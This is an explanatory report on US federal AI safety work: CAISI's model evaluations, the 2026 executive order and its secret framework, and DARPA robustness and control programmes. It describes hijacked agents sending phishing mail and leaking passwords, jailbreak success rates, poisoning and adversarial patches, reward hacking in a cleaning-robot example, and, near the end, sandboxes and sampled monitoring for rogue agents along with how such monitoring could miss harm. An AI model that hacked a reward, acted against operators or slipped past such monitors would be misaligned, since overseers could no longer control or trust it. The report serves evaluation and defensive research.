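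AI and autonomy is one of the strategy's three priorities for battlefield dominance, alongside undersea warfare and space. Military agencies can cite this priority to justify research on controlling autonomous weapons or protecting them from tampering. It less clearly supports a university project on general-purpose chatbots, even if the methods are similar.

Being on the list can also make research harder. Agencies use the list to write export controls, screen foreign investments and vet research proposals, according to Tom's Hardware. The strategy calls for automated security checks on proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, MeriTalk reported. Interpretability researchers often publish their methods and work with colleagues abroad. If agencies apply these checks strictly, the researchers could face more paperwork and have fewer foreign partners because their subject is listed,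 with no guarantee of more money.

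## How CAISI tests models and studies measurement

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with AI developers, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Few of those results are public. The five main evaluations CAISI has published since June 2025 are all of Chinese models, and are the best available record of how its staff work.

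Those models are "open-weight," meaning the developer lets anyone download the weights and run the model on their own computers. Kimi K3 was a partial exception because its weights were not due for release until four days after the assessment appeared.

### Getting and running a model

American companies usually keep their best models on their own servers, so CAISI needs their cooperation to test a model before release. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.

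CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest account of the procedure. CAISI staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers CAISI controlled. They avoided Z.ai's own service to keep the private test questions from the developer. CAISI warned that tests run through that service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

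Small choices at this stage can change the scores. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its own users. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics questions; scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt. Staff then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, so that they would not mistake a fault in their set-up for a weakness in the model. A similar problem had affected AISI's 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1.

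For tasks that take many steps, CAISI runs the model as an agent and limits how much text it can process. The limit for its hacking challenges is one million "weighted tokens", where a token is a short piece of text. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it reads, including repeats, counts at a further 2%. For example, a model that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 different ones, with a total input of 10 million after rereading, uses 300,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 592,000 weighted tokens. Every model gets the same limit, so none can score higher just by working for longer, though a criminal with more money could set a higher limit.

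Companies train models to refuse some requests, and often add separate filters that inspect requests and answers. CAISI tests American models with those filters off when it measures capability and on when it measures safeguards. The trained refusals remain in place during capability tests, so the scores may slightly understate what a model could do.

### Choosing the tasks

CAISI combines public benchmarks, which other researchers can repeat, with private ones, whose answers are less likely to have leaked into training data. In PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, a model must rewrite a working program in a different programming language. Hidden test cases then check whether the new program behaves like the original.

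DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected, but it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). CAISI had committed to its list in advance, so it could not have picked the benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly. It could still have favoured skills at which American models excel when it drew up the list, but committing in advance is a real protection against biased selection, and outsiders could see no such protection in how DeepSeek chose its benchmarks.

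### One result worked through

CAISI turns results from many benchmarks into one number with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The model has an ability θ, the task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

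DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap of 460 points. With that gap, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task should be about 14 times DeepSeek's (10^(460/400)). On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1 and it should succeed 93% of the time. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time. CAISI gave each score a 95% margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the gap has a margin of about 40 points, and the true multiple is between 11 and 18.

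The raw scores show a smaller gap. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's rate at 32% from a subset of them, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a challenge were about five times DeepSeek's. The gap is smaller partly because both models solve many of the easiest tasks and fail many of the hardest, which brings their averages closer together.

A bigger problem is that the method assumes a stronger model is stronger at everything. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999, which should give it about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving any task, yet DeepSeek did better on all three mathematics benchmarks. The single score summarizes general ability reasonably well but is a poor predictor of performance in any one subject.

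For safety, the most useful result is the eight-month lag. If an American model acquires a dangerous skill, the lag suggests roughly how long it will take before anyone can download a model with the same skill and remove its safeguards. But the lag for a particular skill may differ from the general one. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to an American model from about six months earlier (December 2025), but similar in hacking ability to one from only four months earlier (February 2026).

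CAISI also did not report whether V4 Pro refuses harmful requests, resists hijacking or follows its user's instructions. The scale does not measure these behaviors, so a 400-point gain would not show whether a model had become safer or more dangerous.

### What the published evaluations found

| Models | Published | Capability | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks | Far easier to jailbreak and hijack than American models |
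| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 in software and hacking | None reported |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, about six months older | Mixed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well below the best American models in hacking | Did not stop attempts at hacking |

The first DeepSeek evaluation compared three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious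 requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Details of the set-up are unlikely to explain differences that large.

Lutnick concluded more broadly that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The hacking scores support this. In a table CAISI published with its Kimi K2 evaluation, GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the Cybench challenges and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. But on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the two were less than one percentage point apart, and V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests.

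CAISI's staff have also published findings that do not suit that message, which is some evidence that they report what they measure even when a Commerce Secretary would prefer a different result. In 2025 they found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 they found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

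CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics. Its own results only partly support that description. Kimi K2 matched V3.1 on Cybench but scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7% on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark. CAISI also tested the model for censorship as part of its work on foreign influence. Kimi K2 agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of the effect.

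GLM-5.2 had the most detailed safety results. In HijackEval, a private test, a model works as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, where CAISI hides attacks. CAISI first tried 31 publicly available attacks on practice scenarios, picked the best one for each situation, and used it on new scenarios. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps revising its attacks to suit the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not for as long as the closed American ones. Testing only the public attacks would therefore have overstated its security. AISI had drawn the same lesson from its hijacking study in January 2025.

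Its refusals were similarly uneven. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attack code and contained no malicious wording. It seems to have learned to recognise malicious wording better than it recognises tasks that would help a criminal. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI measured how detailed those answers were but did not check whether they were correct, so they may be less useful to an attacker than the comparison implies.

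CAISI compared safeguards under slightly different conditions, testing the American models with their companies' filters on and the Chinese models with no filters added. This matches what someone gets by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it at home, but it may exaggerate the difference for customers of a business that adds its own filters. However, anyone with the weights can edit them to remove the refusals altogether, so CAISI treated its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

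### The Kimi K3 cyber assessment

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after the model's release. One of the two tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. It never reached the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses, while the strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

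In the second test, the model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

That single success shows that the model can do it, but not how often, since one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They also noted that a real network would be harder to attack, because in the simulation nobody was defending the network, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had ensured there was a route to the end.

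### How certain the scores are

Unlike many developers, CAISI publishes an error margin with most of its scores, but the margins can be too narrow. It scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Fifteen days later, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 reported 24% for GLM-5.2, almost three standard errors higher. The set-up may have changed between the two assessments, and the first margin was probably too small.

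ExploitBench awards up to 16 points, or "flags", for progress on each of its 41 flaws. If CAISI ran every task three times, it had 41 × 16 × 3 = 1,968 results per model. Treating each result as an independent trial gives a standard error of √(0.214 × 0.786 / 1,968), or 0.9 percentage points, which matches the published figure. The same calculation reproduces the published errors for the three American models in that comparison. But a model that cannot crash the program will also miss nearly all the later flags, so the results contain much less information than 1,968 independent trials would. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model, at 57.2%, is far too wide for this to matter, but it would matter if two models had similar scores.

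A model's score on these 41 flaws could be quite precise and still be a rough guide to its ability to attack software in general, since V8 is only one program. CAISI sensibly accounted for this problem by giving Kimi K3's overall hacking score a wider margin, because that score came from a single benchmark.

### Guidance and new kinds of test

Staff also study measurement itself. NIST reported that the international network AISI founded has published a list of open questions alongside its recommended practices. CAISI's Applied Systems team has written about the measurement science that AI still needs. NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks is for evaluators who want to run existing tests well. A later draft, the TEVV-Athlon framework, is for organisations whose needs no existing test fits. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework's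 four stages, which take an organisation from its own objectives to a set of tests designed for them. A hospital and a bank could follow the same method and end up with quite different evaluations, which would suit their purposes but make their results impossible to compare.

No benchmark shows whether a capable model makes a person more dangerous. On 24 November 2026, the centre asked for comments on draft practices for answering that question, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). An uplift study typically gives some people access to a model, gives others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and compares how well they do. AISI said in 2024 that such studies would be better evidence than its question-and-answer biology tests. But they are slow, and a model may be out of date before the volunteers finish.

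The centre is also getting others to build tests. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that it was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. Lutnick had named chemical weapons as one of CAISI's main subjects, but none of the five published evaluations covers them.

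NIST called agent hijacking a key area of focus for CAISI in early 2026. CAISI has since gone beyond testing agents and started an initiative on standards for them. Its aims are that agents act securely for their users, that agents from different makers work together, and that people adopt them with confidence. These aims can conflict, because an agent that exchanges messages with many other systems is more useful but also reads more text that an attacker could have written.

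### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, opened a testing service called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) to address the problem of leaked answers. An organisation gives NIST a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, which NIST runs on the hidden data. The organisation learns which models handle its data best, and the developers learn how they compare with their competitors. According to its road map, NIST plans a public leaderboard that gives each score with its uncertainty (NIST (2026)).

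AITE began with three tests and results from one model. All three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). NIST eventually wants AITE to have hundreds of tasks and enough security to hold sensitive but unclassified government data. It plans to expand AITE in four phases but has given no dates for them.

The service measures how well models do useful work, so it overlaps little with CAISI's tests for dangerous skills. It could still help with safety in ordinary use, for example by letting an agency discover that a model misreads its images before anyone relies on the model. Keeping the data hidden also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for errors, so users of the leaderboard will have to trust NIST to find them. Such errors are common enough that AISI had to correct some in the public benchmarks it borrowed.

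### The June 2026 executive order

Until June 2026, CAISI made its own arrangements with developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the main role in decisions about the most capable models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It gave them 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for getting access to models before release. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners.

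Trump did not mention CAISI in the order. The lead agencies consult several offices, including the Commerce Department through the director of NIST. Commerce was added to the consultation after a May draft, which had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compared the draft with the signed order.

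The order reduced CAISI's influence more than its workload. The models still need testing, and CAISI has the agreements and experience to do it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. The classified process also covers only cyber capabilities, so testing for biological and chemical risks remains largely outside it.

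A week after the order, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 30 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) announced that Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had written to Kratsios and Cairncross asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd praised CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated eight days after the announcement, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed that month.

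So the pause either ended or never fully applied to Chinese models. In November, however, an Associated Press story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That description fits the centre's test reports better than its guidance, since the draft on uplift came out two weeks later. According to the same story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

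### What is still secret about the framework

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline and does not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On 4 August it showed the document to selected companies but did not let them photograph or copy it, so some of the people supposed to follow it are working from memory.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people familiar with the White House's discussions with companies. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either condition. During a review, the government would store the model in a high-security setting and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the final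 product. Tests of an early version can miss abilities that appear later.

In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that people in the industry still did not know how to start the process, who would review their models, or how to tell whether a model was covered. The framework has no procedure for publicly reporting incidents that an advanced model causes before its release. Nobody outside government knows what threshold the NSA applies or which "trusted partners" get early access, and it is unclear whether those partners can include foreign governments.

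Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because developers who knew the exact test questions could train models to pass, and a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. But it argues that officials could safely disclose the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director reaches a decision. This distinction is persuasive, because a developer cannot cheat on a test just by knowing that it concerns cyberattacks, and Trump's order has already made that subject public.

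The secrecy matters more because the reviews have consequences. Trump's order rules out any mandatory licence for new models, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) cites events that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies that have seen this have good reason to volunteer. If a test can keep a product off the market, its margins of error and choice of tasks need outside scrutiny, and a classified test cannot get much. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, also objected to the hidden criteria.

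### Chinese models in public, American models in private

CAISI has published detailed accounts of the weaknesses of Chinese models, but nothing similar about an American model since AISI's 2024 reports on Sonnet and o1. This makes it hard to tell whether CAISI is a neutral laboratory or part of a trade contest, and Lutnick's comments on DeepSeek made it harder.

CAISI's defenders can rightly answer part of this criticism by pointing out that its staff do test American models. The count of more than 40 evaluations covers work done under agreements with developers. Testing open-weight models, unlike work under those agreements, requires no promise of confidentiality. Some results for American models are also public. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench with its filters off, more than twice GLM-5.2's score. The tables show that the most capable hacking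 models are American.

The public is not told how American models failed, including which jailbreaks worked, what testers found before release and whether the company fixed it. CAISI's small size is a weak defence, because writing up a finished evaluation takes far less effort than running one, and AISI did so twice in 2024 with the developers' cooperation. Confidentiality and the instructions of June 2026 are better explanations. CAISI could keep its promises to companies and still publish once a developer had repaired the faults.

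Lack of staff better explains the narrow range of subjects. The Associated Press called the centre "tiny", and it has to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, agents and foreign models on a small budget. But priorities matter too. None of the five published evaluations reports whether a model would deceive its operators or act against their wishes without prompting from an attacker. The White House gave unpredictable behaviour as its main reason for wanting research on control, but CAISI has published results on only one part of that problem, hijacking, since it was renamed.

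## DARPA research on robustness, guarantees and interpretability

DARPA funds the development of new methods, such as a way to find out which of an AI agent's hundred steps caused it to fail, whereas CAISI tests models that companies have already built. DARPA was funding such work well before the White House asked for more in the Action Plan. According to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, the agency has invested more than $2 billion in AI since 2018 through a campaign called AI Next, and a later initiative, AI Forward, focuses on trustworthiness. The $2 billion covers AI of every kind, so it doesn't show how much DARPA has spent on safety.

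### How a DARPA programme runs

The programme manager who picks the problem typically comes from a university or company and stays at DARPA for a few years. Several teams often try different methods on the same problem while a separate team tests them, as in IARPA's TrojAI. The programme closes after a fixed term, even if nobody has solved the problem.

Applicants can talk to DARPA before they write a proposal. *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (DARPA, 2024) includes the agenda for an event held by one of the agency's technical offices, with 20 minutes for advice on working with DARPA and 95 minutes for "sidebars", presumably individual conversations with staff.

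Separate testing suits problems where results can be scored, such as by how often an attack succeeds. It is harder to apply to interpretability, where researchers still disagree about what counts as explaining a model.

Six programmes announced since 2019 deal directly with robustness, guarantees or interpretability.

| Programme | Announced | Problem | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | 2019 | Inputs designed to deceive a model | The same attacks on every team's defence |
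| ANSR | 2022 | Autonomous systems that nobody can vouch for | Surveillance missions in a city |
| AI Quantified | 2024 | Guarantees about what a model can do | Theory checked against experiments |
| SABER | 2025 | Security of AI in military equipment | Red-team exercises |
| CLARA | 2026 | Joining learned and logical parts | Benchmarks and hackathons |
| AI Forge | 2026 | Interpretability, control and robustness | Demonstrations to a governing council |

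### GARD and deceptive inputs

DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program in 2019 and closed it in 2024. Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams. The program grew out of a discovery from the early 2010s that changes to a picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make a classifier give a wrong answer. Anyone who can calculate how the classifier's scores respond to each pixel can find such a change.

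Most defences at the time dealt with one kind of attack. In adversarial training, for example, developers add images altered by an attack to the training data, with the correct labels. This helps against similar attacks but much less against others. DARPA wanted defences that would work against broad classes of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and a fair way to compare results.

GARD's evaluators produced its most lasting work. Two Six Technologies built Armory, software that runs many attacks on a defence under the same conditions. IBM extended its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of known attacks and defences. MITRE photographed printed patches in real scenes for its APRICOT dataset. It did so because a physical patch has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, while a digital attacker can set every pixel exactly. All these tools are free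 to use, and DARPA passed some of GARD's work to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

The main lesson from this period is that evaluators have to attack a defence with full knowledge of how it works. Researchers repeatedly published defences that stopped every existing attack but failed against new attacks designed for them. Some of these defences had only hidden the information that standard attacks rely on. AISI's hijacking study of January 2025 found the same problem with AI agents.

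Nobody found a general defence, and DARPA still treated the problem as open in its June 2026 report on AI Forge. It also described a wider set of threats. Attackers can now manipulate the tools an agent uses, or attack a live system over many steps and adapt as they go. GARD's teams had worked mainly on models that classify or detect things, so their results cover only some of these threats.

### A guarantee worked through

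A robustness guarantee is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's answer. Suppose a road-sign classifier scores one picture 7 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and lower for every other sign. Its answer is "stop", with a margin of 3 over the runner-up.

To turn the margin into a guarantee, an engineer needs a limit on how fast any score can change as the picture changes. Call this limit L, and suppose the engineer has proved that it is 2. The size of a change to the picture, d, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixels, where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of size d can then lower the "stop" score by at most 2d and raise any other score by at most 2d, so the margin shrinks by at most 4d. The answer stays the same as long as

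4d < 3, which means d < 0.75.

In general, the safe distance is the margin divided by 2L. An attacker who alters 100 pixels by 0.05 each makes a change of √(100 × 0.05²) = 0.5, and is certain to fail. Covering 100 white pixels with black tape makes a change of √100 = 10, which is outside the guarantee, so the tape may or may not fool the classifier.

A useful value of L is hard to prove for a large neural network. An engineer can multiply together the limits for each layer, but the product quickly becomes very large. If the true limit is 2 but the engineer can only prove a limit of 200, the guaranteed distance falls from 0.75 to 0.0075, even though the classifier is no easier to fool.

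Randomised smoothing is a common way around this. The engineer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and takes the answer that the classifier gives most often. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the classifier answers "stop" for at least a share p of noisy copies, the majority answer cannot change within a distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts the share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the distance is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the signs harder to read. The engineer has to estimate p from a sample, so the result holds with high confidence and not with complete certainty.

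Both kinds of guarantee concern the stability of the classifier's output, not its accuracy. If the classifier had misread the original stop sign as a speed limit sign, the same mathematics would guarantee that it kept making that error.

### AI Quantified and guarantees for general models

This approach transfers badly to language models because no simple measure of distance between two texts matches the difference in their meaning. Changing the single word "approve" to "reject" reverses an instruction, while a paraphrase can keep the same meaning even if every word is different.

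DARPA announced AI Quantified in 2024 to study what anyone can guarantee about a model's abilities. The programme considers this at several levels, from a single problem to a class of problems and beyond. In arithmetic, a tester might want to know whether a model can multiply 37 by 48, multiply any two-digit numbers, or do arithmetic in general. A benchmark tests many single problems, and DARPA is looking for mathematics that would justify drawing broader conclusions from the results.

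Ordinary statistical testing can provide only limited assurance that a model is reliable. An agency that tries a model on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and sees no failures can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such tasks. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the agency would need about three million tests without a failure. The result would apply only to tasks like those in the test, and military users have good reason to expect unfamiliar ones.

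The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes a grant that closely fits this programme. Soheil Feizi and Furong Huang at Maryland and Andrew Wilson at New York University are developing benchmarks that can help guarantee the robustness and accuracy of language models. The value of these benchmarks will depend on whether the team can prove how scores relate to models' behaviour outside the tests, since a benchmark alone cannot guarantee anything.

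### ANSR, CLARA and the use of logic

Another way to get guarantees is to build part of the system with symbolic reasoning, which is easier to prove things about. It works with explicit facts and rules, such as "do not fly over a hospital", and an engineer can check every step. Neural networks are much better at reading a camera image, but engineers can't check their steps in the same way. DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) program, which opened in 2022, combines the two. Its demonstration task is a surveillance mission over a crowded city, in which an autonomous system must work out who and what is there without human help.

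The combination helps most with mistakes in reasoning. If a network detects a truck in one street and, a second later, the same truck three streets away, a rule about how fast trucks can move will expose the error. But the usefulness of a proof about the rules depends on how accurately the network identifies what is in the scene. A drone proven never to fly over anything labelled a hospital can still fly over a hospital that its network has labelled a warehouse.

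Through CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering), DARPA wants teams to integrate learning and reasoning tightly. Companies usually attach a reasoning component to a finished language model, a "tack-on" approach that DARPA considers a limited way of providing assurance.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* lists medical decisions for patients with several illnesses as an example use, along with military planning and supply chains. In a tack-on system, a language model might suggest a treatment and a separate program might reject it because two of the drugs interact. The rejection protects the patient but gives the doctor no better suggestion, and the model may propose something equally bad next time. In an integrated system, the rules about drug interactions would restrict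 the search for a treatment from the start, and the learned part would estimate how well each permitted option works. The doctor could then follow the reasoning through both parts.

The boundary between machine learning and automated reasoning is not always clear, even to specialists. DARPA (2026) amended its call for proposals partly to distinguish between using Bayesian Logic Programs for automated reasoning and using them for machine learning.

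CLARA has two phases. In the first, which Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* describes as a feasibility study, teams develop theory and compare their systems with the best existing ones. In the second, an optional proof of concept, they extend the work to more AI methods and show more advanced integration. DARPA pays teams as they reach milestones, which include competing in hackathons that test whether different teams' components work together. This is demanding because a component that gives guarantees alone may lose them when connected to another.

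DARPA issued the call on 10 February 2026, and programme manager Benjamin Grosof explained it to applicants nine days later. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) placed the work in the Pentagon's budget category for basic research. After the amendment, proposals were due on 17 April, with awards planned for 16 June and work due to start on 22 June. If DARPA kept to those dates, CLARA is too new to have settled whether tightly integrating logic and learning works on large modern models. Earlier attempts to combine the two often did well on small, tidy problems and struggled with messy ones, so CLARA's comparison with existing systems will be its most important result.

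### SABER and equipment already in use

GARD's teams tested defences on datasets and in simulations. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which DARPA announced in 2025, covers AI that the armed forces use or will soon use, mainly in autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. The programme is building an AI red team, meant as a model for others, with the tools and skills to attack such equipment in repeated exercises under realistic conditions.

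The team's methods include poisoning training data, placing physical patches that hide an object from a camera, and stealing a copy of a model by sending it many queries. Researchers have demonstrated all of these in laboratories, but nobody knows how well they work against a moving vehicle with several sensors and a human operator. A patch that hides an object from a camera may fail because radar still detects the object, or an attacker may find an easier route through the radio link.

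SABER can show which laboratory attacks deserve attention, which GARD could not. The public will probably learn little about SABER's findings, because a report on how to blind a working military drone would help an enemy. University researchers who could fix the weaknesses may not hear of them either.

### The programme that the Action Plan requested

In July 2025, the White House asked DARPA to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’* described the request as particularly interesting among about 19 that involved the Defense Department. It also reported that the department's work on "Responsible AI", a favourite phrase of the Biden years, had continued with White House approval.

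DARPA responded with AI Forge, which it launched publicly on 1 June 2026. The programme is new, with its own manager, Matthew Marge, and its own way of choosing projects, but many of its research problems would have been familiar to teams on GARD, AI Quantified or SABER.

DARPA and NSF developed the programme jointly and, according to DARPA's announcement, "in close collaboration" with CAISI. All three gave guidance on the research problems. No total budget has been published, and it is unclear how much NSF or CAISI will contribute.

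The choice of problems began with a workshop in January 2026. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies attended. DARPA divided the resulting 15 challenges equally among interpretability, control and robustness, and promised to revise them every six months.

DARPA justifies the spending much as OSTP did in its 2025 request for comments, by pointing to research that companies neglect because it has no immediate commercial payoff. This argument is convincing for some of the challenges. Few commercial customers need an agent that works across several levels of classified information without leaking from one to another. It is less convincing for others, because every company that sells AI agents needs to protect them from attackers. Eight companies also helped choose the list, which suggests they are interested in the results. A better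 argument for public funding is that DARPA expects AI Forge teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences.

### What the challenges ask researchers to do

DARPA wants interpretability methods that identify the causes of a model's behavior. Many current methods can only show correlations, such as an internal feature being active whenever a model refuses a request. Researchers would have evidence that the feature causes refusals if switching it off made the model comply and switching it on made it refuse harmless requests. DARPA also wants these methods to predict how a model will behave under stress, which is a much stricter test of whether an explanation is right.

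Another challenge concerns failures that appear only after many steps, in systems whose internal workings the investigator cannot see. The armed forces will often be unable to see them because they buy access to commercial models without getting the weights. DARPA wants tools that keep a verifiable record of a system's interactions and trace a failure back to an early mistake or misleading input.

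DARPA also hopes to automate the work of explaining models, since experts cannot study every one by hand. It recognises that an automated system could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much. An operator with a plausible but false explanation may be worse off than one with none, so the requirement to check explanations continuously is as important as the automation.

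The section on control is closer to the concerns of AI alignment researchers than any other part of the federal documents from this period. DARPA distinguishes two ways a model can end up with the wrong goal. In *goal misspecification*, developers reward something other than what they want. A cleaning robot that earns points for each piece of rubbish it collects might learn to tip out the bin and collect the same rubbish again. In *goal misgeneralization*, the model learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. For example, a delivery robot might learn to follow a blue line on the floor and get lost in a building without one.

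One challenge is to build models that can detect the limits of their competence and pause for human input when the stakes are high. Another is to build secure "sandboxes", closed environments that restrict what an agent can do. For the sandboxes, DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from what its operator wants. DARPA's example is an automated scientist that shows "rogue behavior" and has to be prevented from causing physical or digital harm.

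Checking each of an agent's actions before allowing it would be safest, but often too slow. DARPA suggests requiring advance approval only for high-stakes actions, and either monitoring the others as they happen or checking a random sample afterwards. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions an hour, each check takes one second, and 1% of the actions are high-stakes. Checking everything would take almost three hours of computing for each hour of work, while checking only the high-stakes actions would take 100 seconds. The weakness is that something has to decide which actions are high-stakes, and an agent could do damage through a series of steps that each look harmless.

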